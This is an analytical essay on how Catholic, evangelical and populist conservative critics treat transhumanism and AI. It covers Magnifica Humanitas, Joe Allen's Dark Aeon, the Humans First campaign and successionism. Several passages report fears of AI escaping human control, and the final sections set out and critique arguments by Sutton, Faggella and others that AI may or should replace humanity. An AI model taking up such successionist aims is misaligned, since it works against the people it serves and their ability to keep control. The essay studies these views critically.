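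The most authoritative recent statement is Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical, or formal letter of papal teaching. Its chapter on technology, dominance and the promises of AI also discusses transhumanism and posthumanism. The Holy See Press Office's notice, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), gives 15 May as the date of signature and 25 May as the date of release. The signing fell on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. Leo XIV has explained his choice of name by pointing to "another industrial revolution" and to AI.

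Two other Vatican texts give many of the arguments at greater length. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), which Pope Francis approved, compares human and artificial intelligence. *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), by the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, challenges transhumanism directly. Leo XIV approved its release and cites it in the encyclical.

### People as projects to optimise

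Leo XIV objects to thinking of people as projects to optimise. The commission sees the beginnings of this thinking in ordinary life. It welcomes better prevention, diagnosis and drugs, but thinks people who keep remodelling themselves with surgery, hormones or stimulants can come to feel that they own a body rather than that they are one. They can also come to admire an ideal body and dislike their own. In the commission's view, transhumanism extends this dissatisfaction to the whole human condition, and "resentment" towards real life may be a poor starting point for progress.

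This fairly describes some people, but resentment isn't the only reason to want improvement. Bostrom's imaginary 170-year-old wants more of what people already enjoy, and Yudkowsky's argument starts from the love of life. The commission partly allows for this, since it regards the desire to go beyond one's present condition as part of human nature. It approves of surpassing oneself through openness to something higher, but condemns any "surpassing" that would replace or suppress the human.

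The encyclical also distinguishes transhumanism from posthumanism. In the commission's account, transhumanists keep human beings at the centre and want to perfect the body, defeat ageing and perhaps escape death. Posthumanists "in the strict sense" doubt that there is any human form worth preserving, and would let the boundary between people and machines dissolve. The commission calls transhumanism naive and arrogant, and posthumanism a form of escapism.

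The second description fits the academic school of posthumanism better than it fits Bostrom, who values human goods. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* uses "posthumanism" differently, for the belief that technology will change us so much that we may no longer count as truly human. Bostrom is a posthumanist by that definition and a transhumanist by the commission's. So a Catholic condemnation of "posthumanism" may be aimed at people who want to go beyond humanity or at people who see nothing special in it, and these are often different people.

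### Why surpassing humanity might make some lives seem worth less

Leo XIV argues that once we see humanity as something to surpass, some lives begin to look less worthy than others. According to the International Theological Commission, if people must become more perfect to deserve acceptance, those who can't or won't may seem "superfluous". Society could then split into an enhanced and perhaps immortal class and a "primitive" humanity on its way to extinction. Nobody has explained whether money, culture or willingness to experiment would determine who belonged to which class, or who would have the power to decide.

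The commission adds that hospitals and schools exist because people share certain needs. A class of people who never fell ill might see little reason to pay for hospitals. Joy had worried that unequal human species would undermine democracy but didn't say how, and the commission's point is at least the start of an explanation.

Saying that an ability is good does not imply that people without it are worth less. Parents can want a cure for their daughter's deafness without thinking that deaf people matter less. The argument works better as a prediction about how people would behave. The history of eugenics, which Torres and Gebru also draw on, gives that prediction some support. A transhumanist could accept the prediction and respond by proposing laws that protect the unenhanced, or treatments that everyone can afford. Neither would fully satisfy the Pope, because he objects to the attitude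 as well as its results.

He also defends human limits because he thinks compassion grows out of them. People learn to care for others partly because others need them, and to accept care because they have needs of their own. The commission applies this to disability, holding that dependence and vulnerability belong to every human life and that a disability can be an opportunity for "good, wisdom and beauty". It adds that God does not directly will disabilities that people are born with. It thinks disabled people challenge a "culture of waste" that it sees in some transhumanist arguments.

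If limits do us so much good, why does the Church run hospitals? The commission replies that we should neither deny our limits nor resign ourselves to all of them. That is sensible, but it leaves open which limits to accept. On how far enhancement may go, the commission says we need a balance between "what is technically possible and what is humanly sensible". This would give little help to a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug that adds thirty healthy years. Nor would such a drug end compassion, since healthy people of any age can still break a leg or lose a friend.

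Catholic teaching is much firmer on other technologies. The Church already rejects in vitro fertilisation, so it would reject choosing embryos for their intelligence whatever the benefits. Its objection to uploading would concern identity. Joy doubted that we would still "be ourselves or even human" after moving into a machine. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* describes the person as an "inseparable unity of body and soul", and a Catholic who accepts this has good grounds for saying that the upload would be a different person or not a person at all.

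Leo XIV insists that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". Ruling out replacement excludes successionism, and ruling out surpassing seems to exclude even the posthumans that Bostrom and Soares hope for, who would push nobody aside. By "surpassed" he probably means surpassed in standing, since the Vatican acknowledges that machines already outperform people at particular tasks, though the word could mean either. Either way, he commits himself to more than the Pro-Human AI Declaration does with its single remark about altering humanity.

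The commission also quotes a rule from the philosopher Hans Jonas that people should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with "the permanence of an authentically human life on earth". Jonas would therefore count the end of authentically human life as a disaster. This is almost the reverse of Bostrom's 2002 account of a "crunch", in which the disaster would be for life to stay merely human forever. Both have reason to prevent an AI from killing everyone, but they would disagree about what humanity should do after that.

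### Becoming more than human by grace

Leo XIV thinks there is an authentic way to become "more than human", through grace, the help God freely gives. The International Theological Commission traces the idea to Dante, who coined a verb in the *Paradiso* for passing beyond the human. In Christian teaching, God offers people a share in the divine life, which theologians call divinisation and which people can only receive as a gift. The Commission contrasts this with the serpent's promise in Genesis that Adam and Eve will be like gods, a likeness people can try to seize for themselves.

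The Vatican texts take the longings behind transhumanism seriously, including the longing not to die, but deny that technology can satisfy them. They argue that people lack a relationship with God, which more memory or a longer life cannot supply. The commission writes that humanity needs a "saving relationship" rather than an evolutionary leap. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* similarly argues that people who look to AI for meaning, as a greater being with whom to share their existence, commit idolatry and end up worshipping themselves, since humans made the machine. Mares (2026), in *Vatican theological commission warns of replacing God*, highlighted the commission's version of this warning, that a "virtual God" could take the place of the living one.

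This argument gives readers who don't believe in God no reason to oppose enhancement. For believers, it shows that a longer life can't save anyone's soul, but not that it is wrong to want a longer life. A Catholic could take a treatment for ageing and still hope for heaven, just as Catholics now take pills for their hearts. The argument does count against people who expect technology to *be* their salvation. To oppose enhancement more generally, the Church has to rely on its claims about the body, equality and compassion.

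### Does the Pope fear losing control of AI?

Leo XIV holds that machines do not understand, a claim that has little to do with whether they are dangerous. The Vatican had already defended this view at length in *Antiqua et Nova*. It argued that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, with a body, feelings, relationships and a history. When engineers call a machine intelligent, they mean that it produces suitable responses, no matter how. On this account, even a future AGI that appeared truly intelligent would only be performing functions.

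An AI-risk thinker can agree with all of this. Bostrom's superintelligence could turn the solar system into a calculator without understanding mathematics in the Vatican's sense, so long as it is good at achieving its goals. The claim that AI cannot understand or have an inner life matters more for the machine's moral status than for its danger. Someone who accepts that claim has no reason to welcome AI as humanity's heir, and will see the digital people Soares hopes for as imitations.

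The Pope's remarks on alignment are more directly about control. He argues that it is not enough for a few people to align AI, while Yudkowsky complains that nobody knows how to do it. If a company built an AI that did exactly what its directors wanted, Yudkowsky's chief fear would largely be answered. The Pope would still object, because a handful of people would have chosen the values everyone else had to live by. His demand that AI be "disarmed" fits the same worry, since we usually disarm things that somebody could use against us.

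His main fears are therefore dehumanisation and concentrated power. On AI he is closer to Gebru than to Yudkowsky. Like Gebru, the commission complains about distraction, but it accuses transhumanism of drawing attention and money away from people who are suffering now.

Other Vatican texts do discuss catastrophe. *Antiqua et Nova* mentions researchers who think AI could pose an "existential risk" to entire regions or to humanity itself, and says this "demands serious attention". But the passage is in a section on war, and it moves from weapons that kill without human direction to weapons that destroy on a vast scale. It does not describe a superintelligence with aims of its own. The next paragraph calls deliberate misuse by malicious people the "more immediate and pressing concern".

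The commission comes closer to what AI-risk thinkers usually mean. It writes that AGI could have consequences that "risk escaping human control" if people have knowingly let parts of their intelligence weaken. They might then ask AI to manage the problems it had caused, and find that they could no longer stop. As in the passage from Kaczynski that troubled Joy, no machine would have to seize power. The commission thought AGI was "still far off", whereas Amodei was suggesting a much shorter wait at about the same time. But the commission said its questions about human intelligence would apply whether AGI was distant or imminent.

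It also gives the clearest Catholic reason for treating AGI and transhumanism together. The commission argues that both prize a kind of knowledge "without a body, without limits, without ties, and without moral sense". This describes AGI as the commission understands it, and uploading quite well, but hardly someone who wants to keep their own body healthy for 150 years. The link between the two objections is strong for the more extreme forms of enhancement and weak for longer life, the form most people are likely to want.

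### Evangelicals and interfaith statements

Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, opposed altering humanity before they took up AI. Their annual meeting passed a resolution on "human species-altering technologies" in 2006 and one on AI in 2023. The AI resolution makes nearly the same argument as the Pope, that people's value comes from bearing God's image rather than from what they do or contribute.

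In 2019 the Southern Baptist Convention's Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission published an evangelical statement of principles on AI. Its signers welcomed AI in medicine but rejected using it to improve, change or complete human beings. They denied that people could ultimately abolish disease and death without Christ. They expected AI to far surpass many human abilities, but wrote that they did not fear the future, because nothing humans create could thwart God's plan or supplant humanity as the bearers of God's image.

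Someone who takes that confidence literally has a reason to doubt that AI will ever end human history, and can still oppose enhancement. Other evangelicals sound more worried. In May 2025 the pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote an open letter to President Trump. They wanted the country to quickly develop powerful AI tools to cure diseases and solve practical problems, but not autonomous machines smarter than humans that nobody knows how to control. Aguirre draws almost the same line. The letter warns about losing control more plainly than *Antiqua et Nova* does, but its subject is AI, and we can learn little from it about what Moore and Rodriguez think of longer lives or better memories.

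The same caution applies to interfaith statements. In January 2023 Jewish and Muslim leaders joined the Vatican in signing the Rome Call for AI Ethics, whose six principles include transparency, inclusion and privacy. Signing it shows concern about how people use AI, but none of the principles is about enhancement, so a rabbi or an imam who signs it can still take either side on whether humans should change themselves.

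### Believers who see enhancement as a calling

Religious support for radical enhancement predates the computer. Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker, taught that humanity's common task was to use science to defeat death and bring every past generation back to life. He thought the living owed this to their ancestors and that God wanted people to do it.

Two modern American groups hold related views. The Christian Transhumanist Association affirms that God's mission includes renewing creation, including humanity, and that Christ calls people to help by working against illness, hunger, injustice and death. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, which is independent of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, affirms that scientific knowledge and technological power are among the means God has ordained for human exaltation, which in Latter-day Saint teaching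 means becoming like God. It expects science and technology to help bring about transfiguration, immortality and resurrection.

These believers and the Vatican start from many of the same doctrines.

| Doctrine | How the Vatican texts read it | How religious transhumanists read it |
|---|---|---|
| God made humans in his image | Dignity is a gift to the whole person, body included, and nobody can earn or improve it | The image includes the drive to discover and invent, so technology expresses it |
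| Humans are stewards of creation | They may give nature new forms, but in accordance with its own laws | They help to renew creation, and they are part of what needs renewing |
| Death is an enemy that God will overcome | Resurrection in Christ overcomes it, and technological immortality is a naive substitute | Working against death is a way of taking part in God's work |
| Humans can come to share in God's life | God gives this through grace, and no technique can produce it | God may give it partly through knowledge and technology |

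Christian transhumanists and the Vatican disagree mostly about means. Catholics already believe that God can heal a patient through a surgeon, so a Christian transhumanist can ask why they should regard a scientist who slows ageing as a rival to God. The Vatican's best answer is that sharing in God's life isn't an increase in ability. A brilliant person who had lived for a thousand years might be no closer to God than a child is. If that is right, enhancement can't replace grace, but it needn't interfere with grace either, so a transhumanist who never confused the two could accept the point and still pursue enhancement.

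It is also harder to accuse these groups of contempt for the body than to accuse people who want to be uploaded. In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican says both transhumanists and posthumanists treat the body as an obstacle. But Latter-day Saints believe that God himself has a body, and the Mormon association wants to exalt people's bodies along with their spirits. It hopes for better and longer-lasting bodies, while the International Theological Commission asks people to accept the body they were given.

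The Mormon group also affirms a duty to identify and prepare for the risks of future technology. A member could consistently support a halt to superintelligence, as Yudkowsky does, and see the halt as protecting humanity's path to becoming like God.

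## Why do populist conservatives treat AI and transhumanism as one enemy?

Joe Allen, Steve Bannon and other populist conservatives think the same people are behind AI and transhumanism, and that those people want to become gods. Elon Musk, for example, builds both AI and brain implants, and defends the implants as a way for people to keep up with AI. To a Christian populist, he looks like a rich man who creates a danger and then sells a cure that makes people less human. This is a reasonable complaint about someone who promotes both technologies, but it is weaker as an objection to AI in general, since people can build or use AI without wanting to merge with it. Some conservatives who hate transhumanism want more AI.

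### Joe Allen's "great merger"

Allen spent about 15 years as a concert rigger, hanging lights and sound systems, and earned a master's degree in which he studied religion through cognitive science and human evolution. Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, read an article by Allen about digital immortality and hired him as transhumanism editor of the *War Room* podcast.

In *Dark Aeon*, Allen (2023) calls transhumanism "the great merger of humankind with the Machine". He writes that the merger now consists of billions of people using smartphones, and that later we will wire our brains to AI. This definition is far broader than those of Brennan and Torres. Under it, someone who checks a phone all day is already taking part, even if they would refuse an implant and have never heard of transhumanism. The definition is also broad enough to include chatbots. They don't alter the body, but Allen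 fears that children who learn from them will let them shape how they think.

In a later interview with Blaze Media, Allen defined transhumanism more narrowly, as the "quest to use science and technology to go beyond the human". Most phone users aren't trying to do that. His broad definition covers changes happening to everybody, and evidence of those changes doesn't show that the inventors who want to go beyond the human are succeeding.

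Allen told the interview programme Hearts of Oak (2023) that his subtitle, *Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*, has two meanings. The first is a war that people wage on what it means to be human by trying to surpass humanity. The second is a war in which machines come to dominate us and then replace or destroy us. Bostrom wants to surpass humanity but dreads the machines, so he would be waging the first war and opposing the second.

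Allen's best reason for linking AI to transhumanism is that some technologists link them too. Altman has said that avoiding an "us versus them" conflict with AI would require some kind of merger, and Musk wants Neuralink to achieve "symbiosis" with AI. In passages that Academy of Ideas' *The Darkside of AI* (2025) quotes from the book, Allen predicts that people will have to merge with machines "as a matter of survival", and that a few inventors will make those machines. People who don't believe in transhumanism could still be pushed into this if they had to compete for a job with somebody who had an implant.

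The prediction depends on implants giving people a large advantage. They might give almost none against a superintelligence, because a slow brain stays slow when it is connected to a fast machine. But companies could still sell implants as protection, and employers could still prefer workers who had them.

Allen described to The Federalist how Neuralink taught a monkey to play the video game Pong with its brain. The monkey first used a joystick, with banana smoothie as a reward, while two implants recorded its brain activity. Once the computer could match that activity to the movements, the researchers unplugged the joystick and the monkey went on playing. Another company, Blackrock Neurotech, had by then put electrodes in about fifty patients. Such devices let paralysed people type, which Allen calls an obvious benefit. But he objects that Musk and Tom Oxley, who runs the implant company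 Synchron, both ultimately want to enhance healthy people.

A government could in principle allow the medical use and forbid the other. Allen thinks conservatives who expect technology to go "just this far and no further" are deluded, because that has never happened. Aguirre's example, the absence of supersoldiers, suggests that it has.

Allen also sees reproductive technology as an attempt to redesign people. In a passage of his book that The Federalist's interviewer read aloud, he writes that "they" want to rewrite our DNA, grow genetically modified babies in artificial wombs and guide evolution as they please. But he told Hearts of Oak that he doesn't believe in a conspiracy, because the parties involved compete and fight too much. If the World Economic Forum disappeared, he said, the work would continue in Silicon Valley, and if both disappeared, it would continue in China. He thinks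 the technologies all feed a lust for power found throughout the human race.

That is more believable than a plot, but it makes "one project" a much looser idea, since people have also wanted power from ships and printing presses. A couple who use an artificial womb because the mother can't carry a child may just want a baby rather than power.

### What Allen fears from AGI

Allen takes the usual case for AI risk seriously. He writes that a sufficiently advanced AI would beat people at persuasion, deception, military strategy and gathering resources. If AI systems could rewrite their own code, they might copy themselves and mutate like bacteria, and countless others would instantly learn whatever one of them learned. He told The Federalist that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was probably still the best introduction to how AI could go wrong. So Allen, like Joy, learned about the danger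 partly from a transhumanist whose hopes he rejects.

But he calls himself "more agnostic than true believer" about transhumanist forecasts, and told Blaze Media that talk of "god-like" AI was probably a sales pitch. He thinks we should prepare anyway, because one success would matter more than a thousand failures.

He is more certain about the loss of freedom. He predicts a conflict between people who accept the merger and "legacy humans" who refuse it, and who may be unable to buy things, travel or work without the technology. One of his examples doesn't depend on superintelligence. Truckers can protest by driving to the capital in a convoy, but if trucks drive themselves, whoever controls the network can stop the protest by shutting them down.

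Solving alignment would do little for the truckers, because an AI that obeyed its owners perfectly might make the switch more reliable. Allen's worry resembles the Pope's about concentrated power, but Allen expresses it with much more suspicion of governments and vaccines.

The book ends with a "55-Point Plan to Stay Human". Allen wants some machines scrapped, but he mostly asks individuals to refuse technologies. He suggests they ask whether they get more out of a product than its maker gets out of them, and what life will look like in the long run if everyone adopts it. He admitted to The Federalist that he had not answered the question of where to draw the line very well. His questions are useful for judging a smartphone but less so for a treatment for ageing, which could be well worth its price to the patient even if it made the seller very rich.

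### Blasphemy and billionaires

Bannon, who wrote the foreword to *Dark Aeon*, is more certain than Allen. He told Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* that AI is "the central issue of our time" and that once we go down this path we can't reverse it. He said the Holy Spirit makes people in the image of God, "and now this is man doing it". According to Truthdig's *Machine Learning MAGA*, he has also said laboratories are building the Antichrist. Allen told Salon that when Bannon calls transhumanism a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit, he means it more literally than Allen would.

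Bannon's other objection is about class. He asks whether "the tech bros" or the American people will run the country, and he has warned his audience for more than a year that AI could devastate jobs. He joins the two objections by accusing AI leaders of seeking money and power, and also eternal life because, he says, they don't believe in the Judeo-Christian West.

The religious objection is separate from the objection about jobs and democracy. AI companies owned by devout Christians could still put millions of people out of work and ignore the voters, and religious critics would still see immortality as blasphemous if the owners gave it to everyone for free. Bannon's audience hears both charges against the same few men, so it rarely has to choose between them.

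In *The Transhumanist Temptation* (2025), the conservative journalist Grayson Quay groups AI with commercial surrogacy, genetic engineering and medical treatment for transgender people as things that threaten to reshape human nature. He argues that they all repeat the serpent's promise in Genesis. A review in Religion & Liberty Online describes the choice as one between seeing human nature as God's image and seeing it as an obstacle to overcome. The Federalist's *Here's How Transhumanism Infected Everything* (2025) calls transhumanism the main religion of the post-Christian West and claims that it influences even people who ought to oppose it.

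The list makes sense if transhumanism means refusing to accept human nature as given, but that definition also covers people who don't want to be posthuman. A surrogate mother, for example, carries a child in the ordinary way, and neither she nor the parents need to want superhuman abilities for anyone. It is also not obvious why AI belongs on the list. A program that reads X-rays doesn't change anyone's nature, though a machine that people treat as a companion or a god might change how they live.

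Rachel Bovard, a conservative activist, uses the same verse from Genesis but opposes transhumanism while supporting the development of AI. At the 2025 National Conservatism Conference, she called transhumanism an "existential threat to human dignity" and compared its modern forms to eugenics and child sacrifice. She also called AI "the defining problem-solving technology of the 21st century" and wanted America to stay ahead of its adversaries in developing it. She welcomes AI as a tool but opposes using it to replace human relationships, knowledge or craft.

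The four of them give different weight to three fears.

| | Extinction or loss of control | Loss of work and power | Loss of human nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Allen** | Possible, but he thinks the warnings are exaggerated | Companies and governments shut out people who refuse the technology | Central: people merge with machines until they are no longer recognisably human |
| **Bannon** | Central: people are "summoning the demon" and can't undo it | Central: billionaires rule and workers lose their jobs | Central: people made in God's image give way to "Homo sapien-plus" |
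| **Quay** | Not among the dangers in the publisher's summary | Transhumanism distorts politics and work | Central: people reject their God-given nature |
| **Bovard** | Worries more about chatbots as an opening for evil | Silicon Valley's leaders take over the conservative coalition | Central: technology treats human dignity as a problem to solve |

Yudkowsky fears extinction, as do Bannon and, to a lesser extent, Allen, but he doesn't share their fear of losing human nature. Jon Stokes, the Christian AI developer who interviewed Bannon and Bovard for Blaze Media, shares Bannon and Allen's dislike of transhumanism but doesn't believe in superintelligence. He compares the talk of demons to boys scaring each other with ghost stories around a campfire.

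### Humans First

In 2025 Allen began working with people who feared extinction more than he did. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* describes how this led to a campaign group called Humans First. Allen met Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety, a research and lobbying organisation, and by his account they began discussing the group that summer. Allen thought the "doomers" exaggerated, but found their warnings compelling enough to build a movement on. In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated Humans First in California. Allen left *War Room* to help start it and became a senior fellow.

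The group launched with separate coalitions for the left and the right. Alexander McCoy, who had organised events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, led the left-wing coalition. Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party organiser who co-founded Women for Trump, led the right-wing one. She had helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, but took no part in the attack.

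Accounts of the group's politics differ partly because reporters met members from different political sides. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported in March that the group called itself nonpartisan and described organisers from both sides. Spitfire News attended the same meeting in a Manhattan church and found that all three speakers had a background in left-wing organising, while Allen sat in a back corner. Audience members wore merchandise for New York's socialist mayor. Online, however, the group's conservative members were prominent, and its tour had begun in Florida, where Kremer lobbied for a state bill on AI.

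Humans First described itself as "nonpartisan" in March, but it was conservative by May. A month after the New York meeting, it announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" led by Kremer. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the left and right operate too differently to share one group. Allen, who had wanted people from both sides, left the group.

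On 18 May the group released a letter to Trump signed by more than 60 of his allies, including Bannon and Kremer. As Axios' *Scoop* reported, they asked for mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous AI models before companies release them. They warned that these models could help with bioweapons, break-ins to critical infrastructure and manipulation of financial markets, and compared the precautions they wanted to those for nuclear systems and aircraft. They also attacked "unelected elites" for experimenting on the public.

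A transhumanist could support all of those demands. The signers wanted officials to check whether a model was dangerous, and people could still use a model that passed to design brain implants or treatments for ageing. Allen had wanted to defend human nature, but the movement he helped to start was asking for safety checks more like those used to certify aircraft.

Humans First then moved further from his subject by campaigning against data centres. In July it held a national day of protest, and more than 30 people marched in Kenilworth, New Jersey, against a data centre planned by CoreWeave. The local organiser, Renee Spaziani, learned only that day that Kremer had helped organise the January 6 rally. None of the protesters who spoke to Transformer knew much about Humans First beyond its name.

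### The accusation of astroturfing

The conservative writer Jordan Schachtel accuses effective altruists of inventing the whole movement. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, he calls Humans First a fake grassroots group, built with money from "pro-censorship billionaires" to promote AI regulation to the right. David Sacks, then the White House's leading AI adviser, shared the article during the New York meeting, and his post drew more than 21 million views. Musk called the article "troubling". Neither was neutral, since Musk owned an AI company and Sacks was a venture capitalist who favoured light regulation.

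Schachtel is right about some of the group's origins. Two people from the Center for AI Safety incorporated it, and one of the group's organisers told NBC News that the Center had incubated it and given it a loan. Kremer later told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid the loan, and declined to say how large it was. By early 2024 the Center had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which is rooted in effective altruism and backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Schachtel puts the total at more than $12 million. Transformer disclosed that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving.

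Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given the Center money for several years and that Humans First had taken none from him. She said the Center had already spun the group out when she joined. Her reply answers a charge of direct funding, but it doesn't rule out that some of his earlier donations helped pay for the loan. The Center also rejected the charge and said that the less influence effective altruism has on AI safety, "the better".

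Schachtel's claim that the conservatives were duped is weaker. Allen had been attacking transhumanism on *War Room* for years before Humans First existed, and he told NBC News that any attempt to tell him what to say would fail. Schachtel concedes that Bannon's and the broadcaster Glenn Beck's doubts about AI may be genuine, and says the organisers "harvested" such views rather than creating them. It is normal in politics to recruit people who already agree with you, though it is fair to ask who pays for it.

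He offers little evidence that the aim is censorship. The May letter was about weapons, infrastructure and markets. The Florida bill that Humans First supported is more open to that criticism, because it would stop children from opening accounts with chatbot companions without a parent's permission. Spitfire News points out that enforcing this would probably require checking adults' identities too, which is inconsistent with opposing surveillance.

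The Center's leaders recruited Allen and helped give him a platform after he had spent years telling conservatives that a posthuman future was a war on humanity. He would be a strange choice if they secretly wanted that future. Their decision doesn't reveal what they think of enhancement, but it suggests that stopping dangerous AI mattered more to them than protecting transhumanism from its critics. The alliance was loose on the conservative side too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* noted in 2026 that new allies such as Bannon don't necessarily share AI safety groups' most extreme fears.

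### The technologists in the same coalition

Trump's supporters include both populists who oppose transhumanism and some of the best-known transhumanists. Truthdig divides his movement into religious traditionalists, who have the voters, and a much smaller group of transhumanists, who have money and influence in the administration. It counts Musk among the transhumanists because of Neuralink, and Peter Thiel, an investor in AI companies, because he has put millions into anti-ageing research and hopes to live forever.

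Allen described the same division in *Dark Aeon*. He warned that transhumanism is not purely left-wing or secular, and that nationalists, libertarians, religious fundamentalists and people who want higher birth rates embrace some of its technologies. "Cyborgs will vote and spend just as readily as legacy humans," he wrote. He also criticised conservatives who hope AI will finally let them win, because they would speed up the change he fears.

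The two camps have clashed mostly over AI regulation, a dispute that didn't require anyone to take a side on brain implants. In 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Salon reported that Republican senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn opposed the ban, and that Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill and then objected to it. The Senate later defeated a similar measure. In a Pew survey that Salon cites, 56% of Republicans feared that AI regulation would not go far enough.

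Thiel doesn't fit neatly into either camp, because he calls himself a Christian and talks about the Antichrist as readily as Bannon does. Bannon thinks AI companies may be building the Antichrist. Thiel thinks superintelligence might lead to Armageddon, but he identifies the Antichrist with a world government that people frightened of AI might create to control it. Both men expect the end times and think AI could bring them on, but they disagree about whether regulation would protect us or help the Antichrist. Max More's fear of a global ban on AGI was much like Thiel's, though his wasn't religious.

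Musk now describes himself as "probably a cultural Christian", and Truthdig takes this, along with Thiel's theology, as a sign that the camps may merge. But to merge, they would need to agree on more than religious language. Bovard told Blaze Media that she didn't want Thiel at the head of her coalition because "he doesn't share my values". She said she had spent years escaping an alliance in which libertarians set the agenda, and that the alliance had not worked out well for conservatives like her.

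## Is opposing humanity's replacement by AI the same as opposing posthumanity?

No, a person can oppose AI replacing humanity and still hope to become posthuman, or help others to do so. At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused him of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life forms. Musk answered that he was pro-human, and he later started the brain-implant company Neuralink.

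Torres accepts that the two wishes differ but thinks they would have the same outcome. On this view, Yudkowsky and Soares may want to stop AI from killing everyone, but the future they hope for would also end our species.

### Why some people would welcome replacement

Page's complaint contains the main premise of successionism, that a mind matters because of its intelligence or consciousness, not its material or species. In a Wall Street Journal essay, David A. Price calls people who hold such views and are untroubled by our replacement "Cheerful Apocalyptics". According to the extracts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, they think silicon can carry a mind as well as biology can. Price also accuses them of a distaste for the human body and of believing that might makes right.

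The premise doesn't justify replacement by itself. If a conscious machine and a human being are worth the same, neither may kill the other. A successionist needs a further argument, and three well-known advocates each give a different one.

Daniel Faggella, who hosts a podcast about life after humanity, adds that machines could have more moral value than humans. He wants people to design a "worthy successor", one that exceeds humanity in ability as well as moral value. It would need to be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities and kinds of experience. If these qualities are what make the future valuable, reserving the future for humans would waste most of that value.

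Faggella would welcome only some machines as humanity's successors. When Robert Wright interviewed him for the NonZero Newsletter (2026), they discussed whether he is a successionist and which kinds of succession to avoid. His podcast, The Trajectory, has a series on governing AGI, whose guests include Connor Leahy on halting the AGI race and Andrea Miotti on a "human-first" future.

Faggella's premise about value is hard to rule out. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, a critique of successionism, points out that anyone who says what makes a life valuable has to allow that some other being might have more of it. But having more value doesn't give a being the right to take someone's place. I may think a stranger is kinder and cleverer than my brother without wanting the stranger to replace him.

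Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), relies more on the argument that replacement is inevitable. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that AI may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. He thinks nobody can stop everyone else from building superintelligence, and that power eventually goes to the most intelligent. He also compares AIs to our children and denies that human DNA is sacred.

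Inevitability is a poor reason to welcome something. Death is inevitable, but doctors still try to delay it. Parents also don't usually think that a child's potential entitles the child to kill them.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a better argument in a comment on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, because he thought that Soares had misunderstood Sutton and the economist Robin Hanson. He argued that humans and AI systems will probably want different things, and that humans would naturally prefer to get their way, but that we shouldn't do whatever it takes to get it or keep AI systems as slaves forever. We have benefited from changes in values that our ancestors would sometimes have prevented. This argument doesn't assume that machines are superior to us. It gives us a reason to let them have some say in the future, but not a reason for humanity to disappear.

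An early website for Guillaume Verdon's effective accelerationism movement professed "faith in the adaptation process" and a wish to speed it up without limit. Torres reports that Verdon wouldn't object if AI completely usurped humanity, as long as it was conscious and spread to the stars, though Torres guesses that Verdon would like to become a digital posthuman himself.

Requiring the successors to be conscious may conflict with trusting competition to produce them. Competition favours whatever captures energy and reproduces, and consciousness might not help with either. Moravec expected this kind of competition to displace humans, and Bostrom feared that it might later eliminate everything enjoyable in the minds that came after them. Someone who wants conscious successors may need to interfere with the process, as Faggella seems willing to do.

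*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such views will spread partly because AI risk is painful to think about. If our replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable, there is less to dread. This may well explain some of their appeal, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

### Two meanings of extinction

Torres makes the extinction charge at length in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a Truthdig review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The charge relies on a distinction from the academic literature between "terminal extinction", in which our species dies out, whether or not anything follows it, and "final extinction", in which our species dies out and leaves no posthuman descendants.

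Torres thinks Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction. The two count posthuman descendants as part of "humanity", so they wouldn't say humanity had gone extinct if *Homo sapiens* vanished and suitable posthumans carried on. Readers of their book are unlikely to realise this. Torres also expects posthumans to sideline and then eliminate ordinary people, so in Torres's view our species dies out whether or not anyone controls superintelligence.

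Torres describes both Yudkowsky and Verdon as favouring human extinction. In this account, they disagree only about whether the machines must share our values and bring along people who want to come.

"Favour" could mean three things here. Yudkowsky might want our species gone, or he might merely not mind if it faded away without anyone being harmed. Or he might want posthumans to exist, while Torres predicts that they would get rid of us. The third charge combines Yudkowsky's wish with Torres's forecast, and Yudkowsky could reject the forecast.

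Yudkowsky's remaining disagreement with Verdon is also major. He believes that Verdon's policy would kill everybody now alive, and he wants governments to prevent it. The two may agree about what the future should look like, but only Yudkowsky insists that people alive today survive the transition.

### What Yudkowsky actually said

Three of the remarks Torres quotes come from the end of a 2023 question session with the hosts of Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. One host, Ryan Sean Adams, asked Yudkowsky to imagine that in a hundred years humanity was alive and coexisting with superintelligence, and to explain how that had happened.

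In *Transcript Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky replies that "coexistence" is the wrong idea. If there is a "glorious transhumanist future", he expects that somebody solved alignment and that if any humans are alive, the superintelligences "are being quite nice to them". Truthdig leaves out the second part of this answer.

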